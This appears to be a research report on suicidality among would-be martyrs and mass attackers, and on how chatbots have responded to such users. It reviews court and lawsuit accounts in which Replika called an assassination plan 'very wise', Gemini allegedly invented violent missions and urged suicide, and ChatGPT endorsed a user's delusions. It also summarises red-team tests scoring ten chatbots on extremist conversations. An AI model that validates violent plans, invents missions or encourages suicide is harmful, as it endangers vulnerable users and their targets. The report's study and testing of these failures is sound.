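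According to court records, organizations had approached 46% of the recruits in the 35 cases with a clear account of the recruitment, although most of the organizers insisted that every bomber had come forward unasked. Majed and Salah were heading for certain death without having wanted to die. A suicide hotline would have been an odd thing to offer them, and they might have needed only a way to refuse without looking like cowards. Samir is harder to classify, because it is difficult to tell from an interview whether a man is eager to die for Palestine or simply eager to die.

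### Lankford and the meaning of "suicidal"

The criminologist Adam Lankford goes much further than Merari. His *Précis of The Myth of Martyrdom* (2014) summarizes a book in which he searched the lives of suicide attackers on several continents for personal crises, mental illness and other risk factors for suicide. He concludes that they are much like other people who kill themselves, and that scholars had too readily taken their farewell statements at face value.

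Many of Lankford's colleagues were unconvinced. *How many suicide terrorists are suicidal?*, a commentary on his work, puts the number of suicide terrorists in recent decades at about 3,500 and notes that Lankford had found risk factors in about 40. Since many people with risk factors never attempt suicide, it suggests that perhaps 1% of the attackers were suicidal. But this assumes that everyone Lankford had no information about was healthy, and nobody has looked for risk factors in most of the 3,500. So his 40 cases can't establish whether most attackers are suicidal or hardly any are.

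*The myth of the myth of martyrdom* (Sela and Shackelford, 2014) objects that Lankford overlooks religious belief as a motive in its own right. Someone who is certain of paradise may not think of death as an end, and could seek it while enjoying his life. Atran objects that Lankford attributes to personality what the situation explains better. Majed's case supports Atran, because it's easy to imagine Majed at university a year later if the commander had asked somebody else.

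Part of the disagreement is over what counts as suicide. Lankford includes several "unconventional" kinds, among them deaths brought about by coercion or by fear of an approaching enemy. Majed might well qualify under that definition. The psychologist Thomas Joiner has a narrower one, in which people want to die when they feel that they belong nowhere and have no effect on anyone. Scientific American applied Joiner's definition to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and concluded that neither the people who jumped from the burning towers nor the passengers who fought the hijackers on Flight 93 were suicidal. Both groups died by their own choice in some sense, but they had not wanted to die before the attacks.

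Joiner's definition is more useful for prevention because it identifies people who might be saved by help with living. It also shows why the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart in conversation. According to the theories in the previous section, the need to matter and the wish for a close bond with a group draw people to a violent cause. A man who says that nobody would notice if he were gone could be suicidal, drawn to a violent cause, or both.

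### Mass shooters and lone attackers

The evidence for suicidality is much stronger for American mass shooters, though the usual headline figure overstates how much anyone could have known in advance. Peterson and Densley's database, which defines a mass public shooting as one that kills at least four people, covers 202 shooters from 1966 to 2025. Of these, 35.5% died by suicide during the incident and another 20% provoked the police into killing them. In most other homicides, the killer rarely dies by suicide.

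The database's website, The Violence Project's *Research Database*, reports that 69% of the shooters had a "history of suicidal thoughts or attempts". The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) shows where a figure like that comes from. In its earlier breakdown of 172 shooters, 30% were suicidal before the shooting and a further 39% only during it. So the website's label is almost certainly wrong, and well under half of the shooters had a known history of suicidality. The same thing happens with school attackers in CNA's *Trends and Recommendations* (2026), a brief on school homicides from an American research organization.

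| Group in the United States | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 172 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Suicidal before the shooting | 30% |
| The same 172 | Suicidal before or during the shooting | 69% |
| 35 school attackers | Had voiced suicidal thoughts earlier | 31% |
| The same 35 | Any evidence of suicidality | 74% |

Which count is right depends on the purpose. For understanding why someone attacked, it matters a great deal that he planned not to survive. For a counsellor or chatbot talking to him before the attack, the lower figures are the relevant ones. They are still high, and they seem to be higher for the young. On the broad count, 92% of the school-age shooters in the database and all of the college-student shooters were suicidal.

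Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, examined what shooters had said before they attacked. Of 175 shooters, 41.1% had mentioned suicide or self-harm. But the researchers had picked these cases because they contained warning signs, and left out more than half of the 370 shootings they started with. Across all 370, the share would be nearer to one in five. The true figure must be somewhat higher, since some statements never reach a court file or a newspaper.

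None of these figures is specifically about people with a cause. Schildkraut and colleagues excluded terrorism, and many mass shooters are angry about a job or a relationship. About a quarter of American public mass shooters between 1966 and 2023 had extreme ideological interests, and they had been suicidal about as often as the rest. In *Identifying Potential Mass Shooters and Suicide Terrorists With Warning Signs of Suicide*, Lankford argues that the distinction between mass shooters and suicide terrorists is now mostly meaningless in the United States and Europe.

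*Suicidality Among Domestic Terrorists* (McBride, Haney and colleagues, 2024) examined 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Only 19.3% had any of three signs: a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, an intention to die in the attack, or suicide during or just after it. According to the abstract, about a tenth intended to die. Since most of the 320 were therefore not attempting violent self-sacrifice, the low rate is less surprising.

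Among those who killed four or more people, the gap in suicidality between terrorists and mass shooters disappeared. This may be because attackers with no plan to escape can kill more people, or because reporters look harder into the lives of the deadliest attackers and find more evidence of suicidality. *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer et al., 2025) later found that terrorists who killed or injured people while acting alone were similar in suicidality to terrorists with accomplices, and not to mass shooters. This counts against Lankford's treatment of terrorists and mass shooters as one type, and against any simple rule that lone attackers are suicidal.

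Two comparisons of suicide attackers with other terrorists in the United States have different findings, but they can both be true. *Comparing Extremist Perpetrators of Suicide and Non-suicide Attacks in the U.S.* (Freilich et al., 2017) studied far-right and al-Qaeda-linked or inspired attackers from 1990 to 2013, and found that the suicide attackers were no more likely to have attempted suicide before. *Dying to die* (Varaine, 2023) covered 1948 to 2017 and found more childhood abuse, absent parents and relationship troubles among suicide attackers. Earlier suicide attempts are rare enough that a small sample would easily miss a difference. Varaine's evidence is suggestive, but he measured experiences that often lead to suicidality rather than suicidality itself, and a bad childhood is also common among people who never become suicidal.

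### What hindsight adds

Researchers nearly always collect these data after an attack. For the mass shooter database, two coders independently review news reports, court files, manifestos and other public material, and the project's lead researchers settle any differences. By that stage, reporters and police have searched the person's whole life, so a remark about not wanting to wake up, which a friend would otherwise have forgotten, becomes a documented warning sign. Nobody does a similar search on people who make the same remark but never attack anyone.

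The National Institute of Justice calls suicidality "a strong predictor" of mass shootings, but the Violence Project database behind that claim contains only shooters, so it can't show whether suicidality predicts them. The Violence Project's *Methodology* acknowledges that the database has no comparison group and that such rare events are hard to model.

Missing records, on the other hand, reduce the count. "No evidence" in this database means that the coders found nothing, and health records are often private. Among the 25 most recent cases, from March 2021 to August 2025, the website lists 11 shooters as suicidal beforehand. It lists another four as showing no evidence of suicidality, although they killed themselves after the shooting. The coders may have looked only for earlier signs in those four cases, or they may have been inconsistent. It is unclear whether missing records reduce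 the count more than hindsight inflates it.

Questioning people directly would give better evidence. For *Adolescents Engaged in Radicalisation and Terrorism*, Bronsard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) approached all 31 minors in France then facing prosecution for, or convicted of, conspiring to commit terrorism, and 15 agreed to take part. In clinical interviews that included a standard suicide scale, two reported suicidal thoughts, and one of them had attempted suicide. Ten had no psychiatric disorder, and the most common reason they gave for joining was to help the Syrian people. Suicidality was also low in a comparison group of 101 other young offenders.

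*Are Adolescents Engaged in Violent Radicalization Suicidal?* (Dao, Oppetit and colleagues, 2023) then compared the same 15 with 320 adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt. The radicalized group was much less suicidal, as almost any group would be, but it also had more reasons for living. Dao and colleagues conclude that these were not suicidal teenagers who had found an opportunity to die. That is probably right for this group, but only three of the 15 had begun an attack, and two of those changed their minds at the last minute, so the study provides little evidence about people who have decided to die.

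### Refusing the word "suicide"

A further difficulty raised by the French interviews is that someone can intend to die and sincerely deny being suicidal. Islamic teaching forbids suicide, so defenders of "martyrdom operations" call them *istishhad* (seeking martyrdom) rather than *intihar* (suicide). Many Muslim scholars reject that defence, above all where the victims are civilians, but a person who accepts it will hear "Are you suicidal?" as a question about a sin he doesn't intend to commit. Secular militants make a similar distinction, and a hunger striker, for example, would normally say that the government is killing him.

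*Suicide, Terrorism, or Martyrdom* (Pierre, 2025) argues that the deaths of people who seek martyrdom are both political sacrifices and suicides, and that onlookers choose a description based on what their community approves of. Rottman and Kelemen (2014) argue that people intuitively find suicide impure and disgusting, a stigma that suicide terrorism escapes among its supporters. If an AI calls a user's planned martyrdom suicide, the user may therefore hear more contempt than concern.

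The same stigma means that a person's denial that he is suicidal can't be taken as proof. If he is ashamed of wanting to die, martyrdom offers him a death his family could be proud of, and he has every reason to insist that it isn't suicide, even to himself. This is the strongest part of Lankford's argument, and it applies to some people regardless of what share of all attackers are suicidal.

A conversational AI that asks a user about dying should describe the event without calling it suicide or martyrdom. Calling it martyrdom would concede that killing people for the cause is noble. "Do you expect to be alive afterwards?" is a better question than "Do you want to die?" because someone who plans to die for a cause could say he doesn't want to die, even though he doesn't expect to survive. It may also help to ask whether he would want to go on living if the cause did not need his death. Someone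 who says yes sees his death as a duty, while someone who says no, or can't imagine it, may need the kind of help that any suicidal person needs. These questions are based on the distinction between wanting to die and accepting death as a duty, not on any trial with would-be attackers, so how well they work is a guess.

Researchers could use the same questions. Bronsard and colleagues used a scale that asks about wishing to be dead and about thoughts of killing oneself. A boy who had hoped to be killed in battle in Syria could truthfully have answered no to both.

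### Which groups are suicidal

Suicidality is high among American mass shooters, and highest among the youngest. When someone has a private grievance and no comrades, suicide prevention is a sensible part of preventing an attack, even though most suicidal people will never hurt anyone else. Organized bombers seem to be a mixture of people who wanted to die, people who believed they had to, and people who couldn't refuse. Merari's sample of 15 prisoners is too small to establish the proportions, and it comes from a campaign that ended two decades ago. Among non-Islamist terrorists in the United States, the documented rate of suicidality is fairly low, except among the deadliest.

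Much less is known about lone attackers in Western countries who act in the name of Islam, although they are among the people most likely to speak of martyrdom. McBride and colleagues left out 53 Islamist attackers because their database covers only domestic ideologies. None of these figures describe people who talk about dying for a cause and then do nothing, although they are the great majority of those a chatbot would hear from. A database of attackers can't show how many of these people want to die.

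## What happened when such users talked to chatbots?

Few conversations between a chatbot and someone preparing to kill and die have become public. The most complete record is of the 2021 attempt on Queen Elizabeth II's life, because a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and published his findings. The evidence in the other cases is a widow's interview with a newspaper, unproven claims in a lawsuit, or a few remarks by police.

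The chatbots played different roles in these cases. A Replika companion affirmed a mission that the user had already chosen, Google's Gemini allegedly invented one, and ChatGPT supplied information to a man who had apparently made up his mind. A safeguard against one of these roles may not prevent another. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons can still tell a man that his plan to kill someone is wise.

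### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas morning 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where troops under British command shot dead hundreds of unarmed Indians. He had also come to think of himself as a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in Star Wars. Three weeks before the break-in, he had joined Replika, a chatbot app, and created a companion called Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) recounts their conversation almost day by day.

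On 5 December, Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Six days later, Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose. He said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai replied "That's very wise" and praised his training, according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. When he asked whether he would be able to do it, Sarai said yes. It also reassured him about going after his target earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

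Sarai objected to Chail's death but approved of his plan to kill, although he expected the killing to lead to his death. The most likely explanation is that the app responded to the mood of each message, comforting him when he was sad and praising him when he was proud. Moore and colleagues later found a similar difference between chatbots' responses to self-harm and to violence in other people's chat logs. Sarai was also inconsistent about what it was. On 18 December it told Chail that it was "a robot through and through", and the next day it told him that their love was real.

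Chail had described himself to Sarai as an assassin "who wants to die". After his arrest he told a nurse that he wasn't suicidal, but knew that others would kill him. One psychiatrist thought that a suicidal urge had driven him. Hilliard found, more cautiously, that depression had left him "sanguine" about dying. Chail might have denied being suicidal if asked directly, but when asked two weeks before the attempt what would happen afterwards, he had answered truthfully.

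Sarai can't have given Chail the idea, because he had conceived the plan early in 2021, applied for police and army jobs partly to get near the royal family, and bought the crossbow in November, all before he downloaded Replika. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but two on opposite sides of that dispute took a similar view of the chatbot. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement because he was lonely and depressed. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions. Chail also told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". He had imagined a female figure since childhood and came to believe that she and the app were the same person, so even this motive may not have begun with Replika.

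The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and held that he had come up with the idea of killing the Queen himself, before he became ill. The case meets every part of the definition of violent self-sacrifice, since Chail meant to kill, expected to die and believed he was avenging a historical wrong. It also fits the 3N model well. He had failed to get into the armed forces, wrote of his "need for being known", and found a story in which killing would make him matter. But he lacked a network of people who believed the story. He wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so he had shared his plan only with the chatbot, which had called it wise.

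### Sacrifice and private delusion

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a health researcher in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. He had despaired over climate change and had spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a companion chatbot on the Chai app. According to his widow, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity. In messages that the newspaper published, the chatbot told him that they would live together in paradise as one person. His widow believes that he would still be alive without these conversations. A founder of Chai Research accepted that the company's efforts had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging, and the company added a notice pointing users to help.

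This account depends on one family and a selection of messages, and no court has examined it. Pierre was already in distress when he began talking to Eliza. His death harmed nobody else, so it was not violent self-sacrifice, though it was martyrdom in the broad sense if he saw it as his widow describes. His bargain made sense only if Eliza could save the planet. A chatbot could have told him that it had no such power, which would have removed the point of the sacrifice without arguing about the climate.

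As in Chail's case, a chatbot supported what Stein-Erik Soelberg already believed. In August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after posting long conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbot had endorsed his suspicions that his mother was plotting against him, and her estate has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Online Journalism Awards, the Journal's story documented the first known killing linked to an AI chatbot. Unlike Chail, Soelberg acted on a private fear rather than for a cause, so the murder belongs with killings inside a family. It is still relevant to people with a cause, because the belief that an enemy threatens one's existence is among the conditions that Kristinsdottir and colleagues associate with violence, and ChatGPT apparently helped to confirm such a belief in Soelberg.

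### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, helped run his father's debt-relief business. In August 2025 he began using Gemini for shopping, writing and travel plans. His marriage was breaking up, and the conversations became intimate. He named the chatbot Xia, and it called him its husband. He and Gemini exchanged nearly 5,000 messages between 25 August and his suicide on 2 October, according to Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026). That is about 130 a day. His father, Joel, found the logs on his son's computer about two weeks later. Joel sued Google for wrongful death the following March (O'Brien, 2026).

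According to the complaint, Gemini told Gavalas that it needed a robotic body and devised missions to get one. On 29 September, armed with knives, he drove to a site near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a robot. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) quotes instructions calling for the "complete destruction" of the truck and any witnesses. When no truck came, Gemini kept the story going and, as IBTimes UK reported from the complaint, blamed government surveillance. It also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign asset and that federal agents were watching his house.

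After another mission failed on 1 October, according to the complaint, Gemini presented death as the only way for the two of them to be together. Gavalas said several times that he was frightened, and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini told him that he was "not choosing to die" but "choosing to arrive", and that it would be the first thing he saw. He killed himself the next day.

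If this is accurate, Gemini went much further than Sarai. Chail came to Sarai with a target and a weapon, whereas nobody has reported that Gavalas had any mission before he talked to Gemini. But a complaint quotes the messages that help the plaintiff, and the published extracts don't establish who first suggested the robot, the enemies or the violence. Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. According to the complaint, though, Gavalas asked in August whether they were role-playing, and Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response".

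Each side can find support in the transcripts. Wall Street Journal reporters read them for an article reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. They found that Gemini had reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role play, and had sometimes tried to end the conversation, but that the scenario then resumed. Sarai's admission that it was a robot had been just as short-lived. Such reminders are unlikely to help much if the chatbot returns to the story a few messages later. Gavalas could also have taken them as part of the plot, since Gemini had allegedly sent him to real addresses, where he found real buildings.

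Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* acknowledges that its models are not perfect but says Gemini "referred the individual to a crisis hotline many times". The Journal found a couple of such referrals in the final conversation. Earlier that day, Gemini had written of "just you and me, and the finish line". Google's claim that Gemini offered help and the family's claim that it was encouraging him to die at the time may therefore both be true.

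The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it, according to the Miami Herald. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that "no human ever intervened". The same sentence of the complaint says that no self-harm detection was triggered, which is hard to reconcile with 38 flags for self-harm and violence unless the flags were only labels and triggered no action. Google's statement doesn't mention the flags. At roughly one a day, they would have given a reviewer reason to read the account, if Google had assigned one. Review alone might not have been enough, since OpenAI had already banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account before the 2026 attack in Canada.

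Jonathan's legal troubles complicate the family's account. Joel Gavalas says that his son had no known mental-health problems. Chow found that police had arrested Jonathan in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife. He pleaded not guilty, and in September prosecutors agreed to drop the case if he stayed away from her and from weapons. A traffic offence later that month breached the agreement, and he was due in court in October. He therefore had reasons for despair unrelated to Gemini, though they don't explain why he drove to an airport to look for a robot.

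Neither the trip to the airport nor the suicide fits the definition of violent self-sacrifice. At the airport he was allegedly ready to kill for a mission, but no public evidence suggests that he expected to die there. Three days later he intended to die, but not to harm anyone else. The case is still relevant because the same story, with its promised reunion, apparently led him first toward violence and then toward suicide. A company that tracks violence and suicide risk separately could easily miss that connection.

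Google has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. It argues that nobody can bring such a claim over words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or over Google's editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). In MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026), the family argues that Gemini's output isn't speech and that the constitution doesn't protect a dangerously designed product just because it imitates human language. The court had not ruled on the motion as of July 2026. If Google wins at this stage, a jury may never see the full logs. Google has also changed the product. In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson announced a quicker route to support within Gemini and $30 million for crisis helplines.

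### Attackers who wanted information

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

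Livelsberger left notes in which he called the explosion a "wake-up call" for the country and wrote about comrades he had lost and people he had killed. He killed himself and had a political message, but it is unclear whether he meant to hurt anyone else, so his case is borderline under the definition.

Guy Bartkus is a closer example of a user on a path toward violent self-sacrifice. He died in May 2025 when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four other people, and the FBI called it an act of terrorism. Bartkus objected to bringing people into the world without their consent, and in a recording he said he was angry that he existed, so he probably meant to die. An FBI affidavit in the case against an alleged accomplice refers to records from an AI chat program that Bartkus had used to look up information about explosives.

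Nothing made public about Livelsberger or Bartkus shows a chatbot discussing his reasons or encouraging him. If the information was freely available elsewhere, the chatbot may have done little more than save him time. Refusing such requests is still right, since a company can't know which users will fail to find the answer elsewhere. But a refusal wouldn't have addressed Livelsberger's grief or Bartkus's wish not to exist, and neither could be detected from a technical question alone.

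| Case | What the chatbot did | Main evidence | Violent self-sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chail, 2021 | Affirmed his mission, though it once told him to live | Court findings and chat logs | Yes |
| "Pierre", 2023 | Reportedly went along with his offer to die for the planet | Press, from his widow and some messages | No, he harmed nobody else |
| Livelsberger, 2025 | Supplied information, with warnings | Police and company statements | Unclear, he may not have meant to hurt others |
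| Bartkus, 2025 | Supplied information | FBI affidavit | Probably |
| Soelberg, 2025 | Affirmed a delusion about his mother | Posted chats, press and a lawsuit | No, his motive was private |
| Gavalas, 2025 | Allegedly invented missions and encouraged suicide | Lawsuit, and transcripts read by reporters | No, but both elements appear within days |

### Inferring cause from cases

Chail's conversations with the chatbot Sarai are well documented, but its influence was limited because he had chosen his target and bought his weapon before he met it. The claim of influence is strongest for Gavalas, whose mission seems to have appeared only after his conversations began, but most of that evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit. No public case yet has both a full, independently examined record and a plan that clearly started in the chat.

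Even a complete log would leave doubt about how much harm the chatbot caused. A man who is losing touch with reality may spend all night with a chatbot because he is ill, and the conversation may then make him worse. So 130 messages a day could be a symptom of Gavalas's condition as well as a cause of it. The order in which ideas appear is probably the best clue, because it shows whether the chatbot agreed with the user about an enemy he had already named or introduced one that he then acted on. Gemini's alleged remark that Google's chief executive was "the architect of your pain" would count heavily against it, provided that Gavalas hadn't already suggested the idea.

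Counting the attackers who used chatbots can't show whether chatbots contribute to violence. Suppose that half of all young men use chatbots and that chatbots have no effect on violence. About half of young male attackers would still have used one. As more people use chatbots, the number of attackers with a chat history will rise even if chatbots have no effect. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who attacked nobody. They would also need to examine how each group used chatbots, because asking a question about explosives is very different from having a month-long romance with a chatbot.

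The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They came to light because someone died or was arrested, and someone then found the logs and passed them on. Soelberg had posted his own conversations. According to the Online Journalism Awards, a Greenwich resident tipped off the Wall Street Journal, and its coverage of Soelberg prompted the tip that led to the Gavalas case. Two of the six cases in the table therefore came from tips to one reporter. These cases don't show how common such conversations are.

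Sarai agreed with Chail that they would be united in death, Eliza told Pierre that they would live together in paradise, and Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that he would wake to see it. The theories of martyrdom describe people who die for a group or a value, usually with comrades around them. These three men had a bond with the chatbot itself, and dying offered a way to be with it. Reporters and lawyers choose the most disturbing lines, so nobody knows how common such promises are, but companies don't need to know that to stop their chatbots from making them.

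### Someone who turned back

If a chatbot talks a man out of an attack, there is no court case and usually no news coverage, and he has good reason to keep quiet about what he was planning. The record therefore leaves out any successes, so its long list of failures can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail.

The only account of a chatbot's words stopping a would-be attacker comes from Chail. In police interviews two months after his arrest, he said he had been hiding in what he thought was the perfect position when he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. He said he then decided he was not a killer, came out and walked up to the guards. He denied giving himself up because the plan was failing. Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan after remembering those words, and in the chat log, Sarai had written something similar on 11 December.

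There are reasons to doubt Chail's story. He told it from a secure hospital, before he had started antipsychotic medication, and he had an obvious interest in seeming harmless. Four minutes before he surrendered, he sent about thirty people a video announcing the assassination, with a message that his death was near. When the officer approached, he said twice that he was there to kill the Queen. He also told the police that he hadn't cared whether the guards shot him, so he may have dropped the plan to kill her but still wanted to die.

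If the account is true, a single sentence stayed with him for two weeks, although the same chatbot had since called his plan wise. The sentence influenced him because he was attached to Sarai and thought the chatbot might be an angel. But that belief, which the judge treated as a delusion, also gave weight to Sarai's encouragement. A chatbot can't safely rely on that kind of authority, even to save someone's life. The content of the remark didn't depend on the delusion. It was about him and his future, and it didn't require him to accept that he was ill or to give up his anger about Amritsar.

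Some evidence also comes from people who were suicidal but had no plan to hurt others. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The researchers relied on the students' own reports and surveyed people who had kept using the app, so they were less likely to include anyone it had harmed or put off. The finding may not apply to people planning an attack, who may be looking for approval more than comfort.

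Companies could search their own logs for users who disclosed a violent plan and later wrote that they had dropped it. Some of those users would be lying to avoid further questions, and others would never have acted on the plan. But the search would at least include conversations that didn't end in a death or an arrest.

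## How do today's chatbots respond when researchers test them?

Tests give a better idea than the known cases of how chatbots usually respond to people with extreme ideas. Researchers play a user on a dangerous path, or have another AI model do so, and score the chatbot's replies. Many tests are now multi-turn, meaning they score a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Four tests from 2026 cover different parts of the problem: hateful beliefs, grievances that could lead to violence, requests for help with an attack, and mental illness.

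### Ten chatbots and three kinds of hate

For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) study, published in July 2026, Dukić and colleagues had two analysts talk to ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each theme, the analysts played a user in three phases. In "priming" he was curious or aggrieved but did not yet hold extreme views, in "reinforcement" he held them, and in "behavioural escalation" he wanted to act on them.

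Every conversation opened with two fixed messages. The analyst then followed a loose script and could press harder wherever the chatbot seemed to be giving way, up to ten messages. Two analysts each tested ten chatbots across three themes and three phases, producing 180 conversations and 1,800 replies. Both analysts sorted the replies into types and scored every reply for risk from 1 to 5. A reply scored 1 if it rejected the harmful premise, 3 if it partly accepted it, and 5 if it endorsed harm or made harm easier.

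| Type of reply | What the chatbot did | Number | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active intervention with resources | Rejected the harmful claim and gave detailed guidance or sources of support | 662 | 1.2 |
| Active intervention | Rejected the claim or set a limit, without the detail | 239 | 1.4 |
| Refusal to continue | Declined to discuss the topic | 34 | 1.6 |
| Rebuttal | Gave counterarguments or several views without taking a side | 242 | 1.8 |
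| Deflection | Was vague or changed the subject | 109 | 1.9 |
| Uncritical validation | Affirmed the user's framing without challenging false or harmful assumptions | 349 | 2.6 |
| Active encouragement or escalation | Reinforced the extremist framing or urged the user on | 163 | 4.2 |

About half the replies challenged the user, and the detailed challenges had the lowest average risk. Refusing to discuss the topic scored slightly worse than a plain challenge, and presenting several views scored worse still. These averages are partly circular, because the scale gives its best score to replies that explicitly reject the premise, so a type defined by rejecting the premise was bound to do well. The averages reflect what ISD's experts consider a good reply, which may differ from the reply that would change a user's mind. The detailed challenges averaged 441 words, and an angry user might well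 stop reading before the end.

The analysts also recorded whether each reply acknowledged the user's feelings. ChatGPT did so in 43.3% of its replies and never gave a high-risk reply (one scored 4 or 5). Nomi did so in only 15.6% and gave more high-risk replies than any other mainstream chatbot. A chatbot can evidently sympathize with how a user feels while rejecting what he believes. Some deflections did neither, as when an analyst suggested to Replika that Jews who were silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, and it replied with thanks for a pair of jeans.

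### Differences between the chatbots

The counts below include any reply that at least one of the two analysts scored 4 or 5. Each chatbot gave 180 replies.

| Chatbot and version | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab.ai) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI (Llama) | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
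| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya comes from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, and differs so much from the others that Dukić and colleagues mostly analyse it separately. The other nine chatbots gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. The rate was about one in eight for Nomi and one in thirteen for Gemini, while ChatGPT and Claude gave none. Giving no high-risk replies doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, because each was tested in only 18 conversations and a single bad conversation can produce several bad replies.

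Companion chatbots had an average risk score of 2.0, against 1.5 for mainstream general-purpose chatbots, a statistically significant difference. Uncritical validation made up 48.9% of Nomi's replies and 42.5% of Replika's, against 3.3% to 7.2% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. However, Character.ai validated users less often than Gemini did (20.6% against 23.9%) and its average risk was also lower, so companion chatbots are not always riskier than general-purpose ones.

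The set-up may also have widened the gap. The researchers configured the companions as friends who were, among other things, "judgement-free", "edgy" and loyal, and a character built not to judge will presumably object less. The comparison is therefore partly between a chatbot with a permissive personality and one with its ordinary settings, although the set-up was realistic, since people do choose friends like that on these apps.

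Most of the versions the study names are now out of date. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (which makes Grok) had all released newer models, and DeepSeek had replaced R1 before the study appeared. The study gives no version numbers for Nomi, Replika, Character.ai or Meta AI, so it is hard to tell how much they have changed. The ranking may no longer hold, even if the general patterns do.

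### Users who want to act

Dukić and colleagues found that chatbots pushed back no harder against a user who wanted to act than against one who was merely curious, contrary to their expectations. Among the mainstream chatbots, average risk was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in behavioural escalation. The share of replies that challenged the user also barely changed, at 53%, 57% and 56%.

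Detailed interventions fell from 45.1% of replies to the curious user to 35.6% of replies to the user who wanted to act, and shorter challenges replaced them. The analysts also found nine replies in the last phase, and none in the earlier phases, that were vague about violence or treated it as an expected outcome.

The phases were separate conversations, so no chatbot could respond to one person's move from curiosity towards action. The scoring may also have been stricter in the last phase, because replies lose points when their safeguards stay weak "despite escalating user signals". If so, replies in that phase could have been somewhat firmer than earlier replies with the same score. The drop in detailed guidance is harder to attribute to the study's design, and it affected the users who needed guidance most urgently.

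ISD counted no chatbot as suggesting or encouraging violence, and nearly all argued against it. This result depends on a narrow definition, because ISD puts encouraging people to prepare for a fight in a separate category, "paramilitarism". Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Arya telling a user "Arm your household now" and suggesting a patrol of trusted white men.

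Conspiracy theories appeared in 121 of the high-risk replies (56%), and Dukić and colleagues conclude that chatbots are more likely to reinforce a harmful story than to incite violence. But Arya produced 104 of those 121 replies. In the 54 high-risk replies from mainstream chatbots, encouragement of political action, such as protest or local organizing, was as common as conspiracy theories, with 17 instances of each. The replies that encouraged political action were risky because they accepted the hateful reason for protesting. Legal protest itself is usually harmless, and it might even give some people a way to matter without hurting anyone.

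### A test built around grievances

ISD's fixed messages mostly concerned the user's beliefs about Jews, women or migrants. The Elevate benchmark, released in late 2026, deals more directly with the path to violence. It comes from Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand.

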